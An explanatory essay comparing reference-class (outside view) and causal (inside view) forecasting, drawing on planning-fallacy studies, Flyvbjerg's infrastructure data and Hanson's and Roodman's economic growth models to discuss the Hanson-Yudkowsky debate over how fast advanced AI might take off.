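# Evolution and other optimisers versus reference classes as guides to events without precedent

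## The problem of forecasting something that has never happened

Most forecasts rest on frequencies. An insurer estimating the chance that a house will burn down this year counts how many similar houses burned down in earlier years. An unprecedented event has no past frequency, so forecasters have to use other evidence to estimate whether, when or how it will happen. Some use the record of other events that seem similar. Others use what they know about causes, asking what kind of process would produce the event and how such processes have behaved elsewhere. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the artificial intelligence (AI) theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over the two methods in a long series of blog posts about AI, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

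An event can be predictable even if nothing like it has happened before. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, engineers could plot the path of the first moon rocket before launch because they knew precisely how each part would behave. Forecasting becomes difficult when the forecaster has neither past cases nor well-understood parts. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) gave two examples in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US military's research agency: the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000, and the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. They called such problems "essentially unique" and wrote that an expert facing one must rely entirely on facts about the case itself.

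The same report also offers a way round the problem. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict England's share of the world market for personalised urban transport systems in the year 2000. No record of that future market exists, but the forecaster can look at England's present share across many advanced technologies, adjust for the long-term trend in its trade, and then ask how transport systems are likely to compare with the rest. Whether a problem counts as unique therefore depends partly on how the forecaster words the question, and much of the later argument about AI depends on how far such rewording can go.

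### Inside views and outside views

The usual terms for the two methods are associated with a story about a school curriculum project that Kahneman worked on. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) told the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, and the web post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints the passage.

In 1976 Kahneman was on a team developing a course on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some sample lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to get a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'* identifies the team's expert on curriculum development as Seymour Fox, a dean at the Hebrew University. Kahneman asked Fox whether he could think of other teams that had built a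 curriculum from nothing, and how much longer they had needed from the same stage.

Fox said, with some discomfort, that about 40% of those teams had never finished. The ones he could recall finishing had all taken seven to ten years. When Kahneman asked how the present team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average. The members talked for a few minutes and then carried on as before. They finished about eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost interest, and nobody used the textbook. Fox's private estimate had been among the optimistic ones. He had known the history of the other teams when he made it but had not connected that history with his forecast.

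The estimates of 18 to 30 months were inside views, forecasts made by reasoning through the details and causes of the case at hand. The team knew how many chapters it planned and how long the existing ones had taken, and it extrapolated. Fox's answer about the other teams was an outside view, a forecast from the outcomes of similar past cases that sets aside the details of the current one. Those other teams were his reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to use their outcomes in predicting it. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class, so the base rate of giving up was about 40%.

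Kahneman treats the base rate from an outside view as a starting point. It is the prediction to make when one knows only the category a case belongs to, and the forecaster can then adjust it for particulars. Fox made such an adjustment when he said the team was below average, which made an already pessimistic forecast slightly more pessimistic.

Kahneman also warns against making too much of the ending. Fox was working from memory, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of his forecast "surely a fluke" which should not count as evidence for the outside view. The method needs support from elsewhere, and its defenders find it in experiments on planning and in the records of large projects. (Writers also use the two terms for other contrasts, as the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* points out, such as thinking a question through alone versus giving weight to what other people have concluded. Kahneman's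 sense is the one that matters for the dispute about AI.)

Fox found his reference class easily, but forecasters often have several to choose from. In an example from Kahneman and Tversky, a publisher predicting the sales of a new book might compare it with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The widest class gives the best statistics but mixes very different books. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, yet the new one could sell far better or worse than any of them. Flyvbjerg, who turned the outside view into a procedure for forecasting the costs of transport projects, asks in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) for a class "broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be truly comparable", with credible data on a sufficient number of cases. He concedes that such a class is harder to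 choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss outcomes that lie outside all historical precedent. These limits matter little for railway planning, since most projects use familiar technology, but they apply directly to forecasts of advanced AI.

### Optimisation processes

To reason from causes instead, a forecaster has to choose which causes to consider. Yudkowsky chose optimisation processes, by which he meant anything that reliably finds rare, good designs or plans in a large space of possibilities. In his example, if someone jumbled a car's parts at random, the result would almost certainly not travel at all, let alone as well as the original, so the existence of cars needs an explanation other than luck.

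Natural selection is one such process. Organisms copy themselves with occasional errors, a few of the errors produce copies that reproduce better, those copies become more common, and the next errors start from them. Over enough generations, this produces a cat without any foresight, which random shuffling of atoms would never do. A human engineer also finds rare designs, but does so by imagining possibilities, testing them against a purpose and rejecting most of them before building anything. Yudkowsky wrote that natural selection needs millions of years for a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He offered the common label as an approximation, since neither evolution nor people pursue perfectly consistent goals. The label matters for forecasting because it would also apply to an AI that designs things, and Yudkowsky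 built his theory on what might follow if such an AI could redesign itself.

### Three questions about advanced AI

Predictions about advanced AI often run together three questions that can have quite different answers.

One question is when advanced AI will arrive. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Authors define AGI differently, and a predicted date means little without the definition behind it. Participants in *Define AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work*, a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, debated a threshold of 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which concerns employment as much as ability.

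Another question is how fast AI will improve once it reaches roughly human ability. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from that level to far beyond it, could in principle last hours or decades.

A fast takeoff does not settle the remaining question of whether one project will get far ahead of all the others. If many firms and countries improve together and copy one another's advances, AI could transform the world quickly without leaving anyone in sole control of it.

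A forecaster can expect a fast change without expecting a very unequal one. Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post of June 2008, used the history of economic growth to forecast that the next great change would be very fast but would bring only moderate inequality between those who started it and everyone else. Yudkowsky had refused to put any date on AI in a 2005 exchange on a mailing list, but his views on what would happen after its arrival were strong enough to make takeoff his main concern.

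The scenario known as "foom" combines a claim about how fast AI will advance with a claim about who will lead. In the version that *Foom & Doom 1* describes, a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses a stricter definition, under which AI goes from the ability of one human to that of human civilisation in days or hours. A forecaster can accept the speed and still doubt that a small team would have no competitors.

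### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky had begun to disagree about method three years earlier, on the mailing list extropy-chat. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process behind an innovation without checking how long similar innovations took. Yudkowsky (2005), in a reply under the same title, answered that no past situation was similar enough to AI for an outside view of its arrival. Hanson proposed using all the occasions on which someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it had ever happened. One could then count how many of those predictions came true, and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that whoever picks such a class already has a good idea of what the count will show. He argued that Fox's class, unlike Hanson's, had been obvious before anyone asked the question. Hanson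 replied that inside views go wrong so often that a rough outside view will usually do much better.

The argument resumed on Overcoming Bias, a blog where Hanson had been writing since November 2006 and to which Yudkowsky also contributed. Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University who had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. Hanson's June 2008 post started the first round, and Yudkowsky answered the next day with *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue in which Plato infers from the cycle of sleeping and waking that the dead must return to life, and treats any objection as special pleading. The main series ran through November and December, with guest posts by Carl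 Shulman and James Miller. The two men debated live in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the question was whether the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry did.

In a post of 18 November 2008 called "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed what he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and would more likely than not appear within a century. Some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Long-term historical trends suggest what is coming, though not strongly, and mathematics and deep insight can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies. The two differed modestly over the most likely route. Hanson expected emulation, software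 that reproduces the workings of a real human brain, to succeed first, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI directly.

Their largest disagreement was about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1%. Yudkowsky, he wrote, "seems to put it as over 10%". Both figures are Hanson's, although Yudkowsky's reply, as the book prints it, does not dispute the number and objects only to being credited with an idea he traced to the mathematician I. J. Good. As stated, the figures are at least a factor of ten apart, and the real gap may have been much wider because "over 10%" has no upper limit. The figures also exclude a sudden rise by an emulated brain or by several projects together.

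Hanson attributed the gap to the concepts each man relied on. His own came mostly from economists who study growth, while he thought Yudkowsky had developed his own concepts, which few other analysts had yet adopted or tried on diverse events. On the same day, Yudkowsky posted his own account of when each method works. He accepted the outside view for problems like the curriculum, where many similar cases exist and people tend to be optimistic. For things that are new because the underlying causes have changed, he recommended what he called the "weak inside view", which means picturing the causal process and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions where the evidence strongly favours one side.

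Neither man held that one method was always better. In *Parsing The Parable*, his answer to the Plato dialogue, Hanson wrote that inside and outside views usually have comparable value and that greater uncertainty weakens both. In a later comment on *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, he agreed that the two views form a continuum.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what to trust when forecasting something without precedent. Hanson would start from concepts and trends that had already made sense of many past changes, and would expect anyone who claimed an exception to justify it. Yudkowsky would set a trend aside once the causes behind it were about to change, and reason about those causes directly, even if that left him with no numbers to offer.

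## The case for reference classes

Defenders of the outside view begin with how badly people forecast their own work. Planners tend to underestimate how long a job will take and how much it will cost, even after many disappointments. Forecasters would have little need for reference classes if thinking carefully about the job corrected these errors. Psychologists have tested this with students, and researchers on large projects have compared budgets with final costs.

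### Experiments on planning

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five studies with university students in Canada. In the first, an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students in the final semester of their honours thesis and asked when each would hand it in. The 33 who finished before the researchers stopped keeping records had predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, and slightly under half of the students met them.

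The predictions did contain information, since students who named later dates generally finished later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. The students seem to have known quite well how much work they had left relative to one another, while all misjudging how long it would take.

In another of the studies, 78 students spoke their thoughts aloud while estimating when they would finish a school assignment. On average, 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 7% concerned past experience, and 3% concerned problems that might come up. They were 84% confident of finishing by the time they named, but 44% of them did. Most could remember an earlier assignment that had run late, but they tended to attribute the delay to something temporary and specific to that occasion. They were less likely to explain a friend's lateness that way.

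Buehler and colleagues then tried to change the predictions. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and the computer secretly recorded when each student finished. They randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group only predicted when they would finish. Another first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The last group did the same, then worked out when they would finish this one if they kept to their habit, and wrote a plausible story in which that happened.

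| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and connected them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling the past did little by itself. The students remembered that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but still predicted that this time they would finish well ahead of it. Connecting the past to the present removed the optimism, and defenders of the outside view usually cite this result. But the predictions were no more accurate, since the errors were as large as before and now fell on both sides. The researchers also could not tell whether thinking about the past had helped, or whether writing any gloomier story would have worked as well.

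In the final study, other students predicted when members of the first group would finish. These observers mentioned the members' past record far more often than the members themselves had (48% against 2%). The members had been too optimistic, but the observers overestimated the time needed, guessing 8.5 days on average when the true figure was 6.8.

### Flyvbjerg's procedure

A student finishing a tutorial is in a very different position from a government building a railway, and Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, grants that it is an open question how far laboratory results on optimism apply to real projects. His own evidence comes from construction records. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, compared final costs with the budgets governments had when they decided to build. After adjusting for inflation, 58 rail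 projects cost an average of 44.7% more than planned, 33 bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and 167 roads 20.4% more. Nine out of ten projects ran over budget, and estimates did not improve over the 70 years the records covered.

Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, a three-step method that the UK Department for Transport adopted in 2004. His figures for roads illustrate how it works.

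1. **Choose the class.** The analysts sorted transport projects into types and checked statistically that the risk of overrun was similar within each type. The class for roads contained 172 completed projects.
2. **Build the distribution.** They ranked the projects by overrun and worked out what share had stayed below each level. In 40% of the road projects the overrun was at most 10%, and in 80% of them it was at most 32%.
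3. **Place the new project in it.** Suppose planners estimate that a motorway will cost £100 million, and they will accept only a 20% chance of overspending. They add 32% and budget £132 million. If they can live with an even chance, they add 15% and budget £115 million.

Planners may use a smaller addition only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than the people behind the earlier projects did.

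The first practical use came in October 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The consultants Ove Arup, reviewing the plan for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, thought the estimate looked rigorous. They then applied the figures for rail and found that the project needed a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. The promoters' allowance of 25% was therefore too small to give them even a 50% chance.

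Arup reached this result without having to find a mistake in the promoters' reasoning, which Flyvbjerg regards as the method's great advantage. A planner working from the inside has to imagine each thing that might go wrong, and there are too many. The final cost of a railway includes the cost of strikes, redesigns and bad ground, whether or not anyone foresaw them. A distribution of final costs therefore accounts for dangers that nobody on the new project has thought of, provided they are about as common and as serious as those on past projects.

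The method also corrects for dishonesty. Flyvbjerg argues that honest technical errors would scatter around zero and shrink as forecasters learned, but the overruns didn't follow either pattern. He blames a mixture of optimism and deliberate underestimation by people who want their projects approved. One engineer told a consultant that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Other construction researchers dispute how much of the overrun each of these causes explains.

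If Flyvbjerg is right about the dishonesty, though, the overruns are weaker evidence against the inside view than they seem. A promoter who understates a budget to win funding may have privately estimated the real cost accurately. The records are a good reason to correct published budgets, but they tell us less about how well careful causal reasoning can work when nobody gains from a low number.

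### Forecasters with nothing to sell

The Good Judgment Project avoids that difficulty because its forecasters had no projects to promote. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran it as an entry in a forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as a fatal violent incident in the South China Sea in 2013.

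The organisers scored them with the Brier score, which sums the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives 80% to one of two outcomes each time, and is right 80% of the time, scores 0.32 on average.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that the project gave some volunteers, chosen at random, less than an hour of training. It covered base rates and comparison classes along with other topics, including common biases and how to update on new evidence. The trained forecasters did 6 to 11% better than the untrained ones in each of the four years, which is a modest gain but a large one for so little training.

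In the last year, trained forecasters also ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, written for the research group AI Impacts, notes that using comparison classes was the only lesson associated with significantly better forecasts. He also cites an older result from Tetlock, who collected predictions from political experts between 1987 and 2003 and found that simply extrapolating the trend in each case beat all of the human forecasters.

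The tick-box result has a weakness, because the forecasters chose when to use a comparison class. They may have done so mostly on questions where a good class was easy to find, and those questions may have been easier to forecast. The randomised part of the experiment also included, in the first year, a separate group trained in scenarios, who learned to identify causal drivers, challenge their assumptions and consider best and worst cases. Their scores improved by 11%, against 10% for the group that studied base rates and probability. The experiment shows that a little training in disciplined thinking helps, but not that base rates help more than disciplined thinking about causes.

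Forecasters often have a handful of similar cases but no dataset. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a method for that situation by asking experts to predict the outcomes of eight real conflicts. Experts using their own judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. In the structured method, experts listed as many analogous situations as they could, rated how similar each was to the target conflict, and matched each analogy's outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived the forecast from those answers, so the experts could not override it. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% among experts who had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

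The 60% figure should be read with caution because the experts in that group were there because they knew a close parallel at first hand, not because they had been assigned to it, and some conflicts have more parallels than others. Green had also tested role playing, in which people act out the parties to a conflict and the forecaster uses whatever they decide. In one comparison, role playing was right 62% of the time and structured analogies 45%. Role playing works by imitating the process that produces the outcome, so it is closer to Yudkowsky's approach than to Hanson's.

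Unaided expert opinion did badly in these experiments, and confidence was no guide to its quality. In another study by the same researchers, experts were right in 28% of the forecasts they felt most sure of and 41% of those they felt less sure of, according to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

### "This time is different"

Reference classes can't help with an unprecedented event if no past case applies to it. Defenders of the outside view answer that people nearly always claim none applies, and are usually wrong. Flyvbjerg calls this habit uniqueness bias, the tendency to see one's own project as more unusual than it is. The Project Management Institute, the largest body in the field, encourages it by defining a project as work to create a "unique" result. California has never built a high-speed railway, but its planners can use the records of the dozens built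 elsewhere.

*Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) examined 219 projects and found that the ones people perceived as more unique performed worse. *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025), the same team's later work on more than 1,300 IT projects, makes it less likely that this is only because unusual projects are harder. Perceived uniqueness still went with poor performance, even though it had no correlation with how unique a project really was. This suggests that a forecaster's feeling that a case is exceptional is not evidence that it is.

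Truly new projects can also form a reference class. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, describe a RAND Corporation study of 44 "pioneer" chemical plants. The plants cost more than twice their initial estimates on average, and a year after starting up, about half were producing less than 75% of their intended output. A company building the first plant of its kind can still learn from these figures how such projects usually go. Hanson suggested the same approach in 2005, when he proposed counting the outcomes of earlier events that people had called unprecedented.

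The engineers of the Apollo moon programme could calculate the rocket's path in advance, but they were much worse at estimating the programme's cost. As Flyvbjerg tells it, they first estimated $10 billion, then went up to $13 billion after NASA's leaders objected that the figure assumed everything would work. The leaders raised it to $20 billion to allow for the unknown, and the programme came in on budget. They also rejected the idea that Apollo was too exceptional for ordinary management, arguing that the necessary knowledge and technology already existed. The leaders based their increase on judgement, not a reference class, but both approaches reflect a distrust of plans in which every part goes right.

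That distrust has a mathematical basis. Adding detail to a story usually makes it easier to picture, but each detail is one more thing that has to be true. If a prediction depends on ten steps, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability of the whole chain is 0.9^10, or about 35%, even though each step would look convincing on its own. The danger is greater when nobody has tested the steps, because the 90% figures are then guesses too, and people tend to overestimate their own reliability. In one survey that Flyvbjerg cites, chief financial officers gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the next year's stock market return. The return should have fallen outside their ranges 20% of the time, but it did so 67% of the time.

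However, multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one scenario gives only the probability of that scenario. If several independent routes lead to the same event, the event may be much more likely than any one of them, and it can be probable even when each route is improbable.

Yudkowsky accepts much of this for ordinary work. In *Planning Fallacy*, he advises anyone whose task is broadly similar to past projects to ask how long those projects took and ignore the special features of their own task. He writes that the answer will sound far too long but is true.

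### The conditions behind the evidence

The successes have some features in common that forecasts of advanced AI may lack.

Most of these reference classes contained many cases. With 172 roads, about 34 projects lie above the 80% mark, enough to place that mark with reasonable confidence. Three or four cases are too few to locate it, and one unusual case can greatly change the average. The problem is worse where extreme outcomes matter most. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared 23 types of project and found that rare, very large overruns dominate the risk in IT. A small sample of past projects may easily contain none of these overruns.

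Railway budgets have been too low for 70 years, presumably because the people and incentives behind them changed little. But a reference class can fail after a much smaller change than the arrival of AI. The students with the computer tutorial said they normally finished assignments about 1.3 days before the deadline. Had they predicted the same for the tutorial, they would have been too pessimistic by about two and a half days on average, while those who ignored their history were too optimistic by only 1.3 days. The tutorial looked like their other assignments, and Buehler and colleagues did not know why the students finished it so far ahead of the deadline.

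Tournament forecasters learned the outcomes quickly. Most questions concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, so a volunteer who chose reference classes badly could see the error and adjust. IARPA also picked questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, which excluded most events that nearly everyone thinks impossible. Kokotajlo points out that political events become much harder to predict five or more years ahead, and concedes that the outside view may be useless for some questions about advanced AI. He still recommends using it far more than comes naturally, because people who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on others, which suggests a general skill.

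The tournament extends the method somewhat beyond routine cases. Its questions included whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done. But countries had defaulted, left currency unions and negotiated under pressure before, so a forecaster could build a reference class from those precedents. The experiments therefore support looking for precedents even when an event is strictly new, as long as known processes would produce it. They did not test the method on an event whose causes are also new, and Flyvbjerg concedes a similar limit for outcomes beyond all precedent.

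Who makes the forecast also matters. In the planning experiments, people were optimistic when predicting their own work and pessimistic when predicting someone else's. An AI company that announces a release date is in the position of the thesis students, and the record of pioneer plants is a good reason to expect delays. Hanson and Yudkowsky were outsiders asking what would happen after somebody else succeeded. No experiment here shows which way such people err, so a base rate from project planning cannot simply correct their forecasts. This evidence still gives outsiders reason to widen their margins of error and to distrust any long argument that nobody has checked. To get a number, they need a class of past changes on the same scale as the one in question.

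## Two reference-class forecasts of advanced AI

Hanson found changes on that scale in the history of economic growth. The world economy has a few times gone from one steady rate of growth to a much faster one, and he used those changes to estimate how fast it would grow after the next one. In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that someone would build AGI by 2036, using little more than how long people had been trying and how much effort they had put in. Both men published enough of their arithmetic for a reader to redo it, and both answers depend heavily on choices that the historical record does not settle.

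### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) looked for growth modes, long periods in which population or output doubles at a roughly steady rate. He started from estimates of world output that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from old population figures. Until modern times most people lived close to subsistence, so population roughly measures economic output. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer ones from genetic research, giving him 54 data points going back to two million BC.

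The hunter population grew from about 10,000 protohumans two million years ago to about 4 million people when farming began. That 400-fold growth took between eight and nine doublings, each lasting about 230,000 years on average. For the time before humans, Hanson used fossils, which show that the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. He admitted that brain size isn't obviously a measure of output, but thought an economy couldn't begin until some land animal had hands and a human-sized brain.

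| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 148 times |
| Farmers | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 57 times |

If the next transition brings a similar speed-up, the new doubling time is today's fifteen years, or about 780 weeks, divided by one of these ratios. That gives about 14 weeks for a ratio of 57, about 5 weeks for 148, and about 3 weeks for 267.

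Hanson preferred shorter forecasts of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. These come from a different fit to the same data, so applying the table's ratios to 15 years does not produce them.

The 15-year figure belongs to a fit in which total output is the sum of the output of each mode, as if the old and new economies grew side by side without affecting each other. To match the data, this fit needed an extra term between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which the table above leaves out. Hanson found the term hard to interpret. It seemed to be there only because industry took over more slowly than a plain sum allows. He therefore tried a formula in which the speed of the changeover can vary:

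total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode and y is the output of the new one. When a is 1, the formula is a sum. Higher values of a make the switch more abrupt, and values near zero make it very gradual. The best fit was a = 2.4 for the move to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. It was a = 0.094 for the move to industry, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology then improved farming.

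If the changeover was that gradual, the move to industry was still under way in 2000, and the 15-year doubling time blended a slow old mode with a faster new one. In Hanson's fit, the new mode alone doubled every 6.3 years and would overtake the old one in 2020. The speed-ups in this version are about 152, 246 and 144, and dividing 6.3 years by each gives his figures, apart from rounding.

The forecast of one to two weeks therefore starts from a growth rate that nobody had observed in the world economy. The two fits describe the past about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, so the data give little reason to prefer either. If the 58-year term counts as a separate mode, the 57-fold speed-up splits into steps of about 15-fold and 4-fold. Hanson's sample forecasts from that version run from 0.05 to 4 years, so the paper as a whole supports doubling times from nine days to four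 years.

Hanson retold the argument for engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* in 2008. He took the 15-year doubling time, assumed a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, and wrote that the economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Those numbers give 3 to 13 weeks. The 6.3-year doubling time would give 1.3 to 5.5 weeks, which is close to what he published.

The method does better when tested on the past. A forecaster in 1700 who knew only the speed-ups of 148 and 267 and applied them to the farming economy's doubling time of 860 years would have predicted a new doubling time of about three to six years. The actual figure was 15 years, or 6.3 on Hanson's preferred fit. The forecast would have been off by up to a factor of five, compared with a factor of 57 for someone who assumed that farming growth would continue.

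### When the next mode might come, and why it might be AI

To estimate the date, Hanson assumed that each growth mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. By the count in IEEE Spectrum, the economy doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming, and ten so far under industry, which would make the next transition overdue. If industry also lasts for 16 doublings, as the era of brain growth did, the transition would come around 2075. Other versions of the calculation in the 1998 paper give dates from 1963 to 2162.

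Hanson tested his formulas by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The other formula predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the overtaking date at 2060 instead of 2020, although its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed. He concluded that the method predicts timing less reliably than rates. Because the industrial mode had already begun by 1900, the test doesn't show that anyone could have dated the start of a new mode.

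A new mode could be present long before it shows up in total output. Many parts of an economy grow faster than the whole, but they nearly always slow down once the size of the rest limits them. Very rarely, in Hanson's account, one of them changes the economy so deeply that everything else starts to grow at its pace. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. Hanson took this as a weak hint that the industrial mode came from a new way of spreading knowledge.

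Once such a change became visible, it would proceed quickly. In one of his illustrations, a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first noticeably affects growth in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

These figures contain no data on AI. Hanson linked them to AI by asking what could speed up a whole economy, and he first ruled out changes that affect only one sector. He argued in IEEE Spectrum that even radical nanotechnology would mainly make capital for manufacturing cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of US output. Wages, by contrast, made up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Machines that could do most mental work would relieve the shortage of human labour. A factory could make them much faster than people can raise and train a child, and their cost would fall as fast as the cost of computing.

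That is reasoning from causes, so the forecast combines the two methods. Hanson took the size of the speed-up from the reference class and the reason for it from an inside view. He has since kept to the main outline. In a later restatement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he names AI as the most likely cause of the next transition, either as brain emulations or in more alien forms. He now expects the transition to take roughly a decade, whereas his 2008 blog post said a few years at most.

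### Who would gain

Hanson also used the earlier transitions to argue against a sudden takeover by one AI project. He wrote in *Outside View of Singularity* that those who started each transition seemed to gain less, relative to everyone else, than those who started the previous one, and he suggested three causes for this.

The most important change for AI is that knowledge leaks more easily than it used to. The more easily others can copy an advance, the less its inventors displace them. An animal's rivals can't copy its better brain, so the improvement spreads only as the animal's descendants replace theirs. But people who saw their neighbours farming could take up farming themselves.

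Groups have also come to depend on one another over larger areas. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, to which it was closely tied. Western Europe as a whole gained much more on the rest of the world.

Finally, the economy now doubles in fewer generations than it once did. At 25 years per generation, a doubling took about 9,000 generations of hunters and 34 generations of farmers, and takes less than one today. If a lead lasts for some fixed fraction of a doubling, the leaders now have fewer generations to pull ahead.

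Hanson admitted that this last cause is sensitive to the length of a generation, which AI could change drastically. Programs can copy themselves in minutes, so even a two-week doubling time could contain a great many generations. He considered the other two trends robust. A commenter on the post objected that leaking might stop too, because a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers, whereas farming and industrial techniques are hard to hide from imitators.

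The evidence is thin in any case. Hanson gave no measurements of how much the first movers gained, so the trend consists of his ranking of a handful of events, some of them prehistoric. His forecast for emulated workers also includes a good deal of inequality. In IEEE Spectrum he expected employers to make vast numbers of copies of the few most productive minds, with "large first-mover advantages and winner-take-all effects". But a labour market full of copies of one person could still have many competing owners, and he thought a single owner unlikely. Eight years later, according to notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he found a massive rise in growth rates plausible in principle but still thought it very unlikely that a single superintelligent AI would cause it.

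### Steps or a smooth curve

Hanson had only three ratios, which is too few to establish much about the next one. Even if the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as the others, each of the four is equally likely to be the largest, and equally likely to be the smallest. The next one therefore has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of 57 to 267. Excluding the brain era, whose figures don't measure output, leaves only two ratios and raises that chance to two in three.

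Errors in the ancient figures change the ratios relatively little. If there were 100,000 protohumans two million years ago instead of 10,000, the hunters' doubling time becomes about 375,000 years, and the speed-up at farming rises from 267 to about 435, a factor of 1.6. It would be a more serious problem if growth was never steady for long enough to have a doubling time, because then the modes would not exist.

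David Roodman, then a colleague of Davidson's, fitted output since 10,000 BC with a smooth curve instead. He explained the work for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) and gave the mathematics in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), which he subtitled "An outside view". At its simplest, his model says that the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

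growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B were zero, growth would be steady. Roodman estimated it at 0.55. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 13.7 and the one after that 9.3. The endless series, including the first 20 years, adds up to about 63 years, so output would become infinite on a definite date. Roodman's full model, with random shocks and depreciation, has a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

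The acceleration follows from a standard premise in economics, that any number of people can use an idea at once. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it doubles its labour, capital and skills, output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, output doubles again, to 4. It can now invest four times as much as before, which raises each input from 2 units to 6 and output ninefold, to 36.

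Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could shoot up or collapse, rather than as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy did both in quick succession. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of the same kind to world population and projected, evidently tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked eight years later and has since halved, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating such curves.

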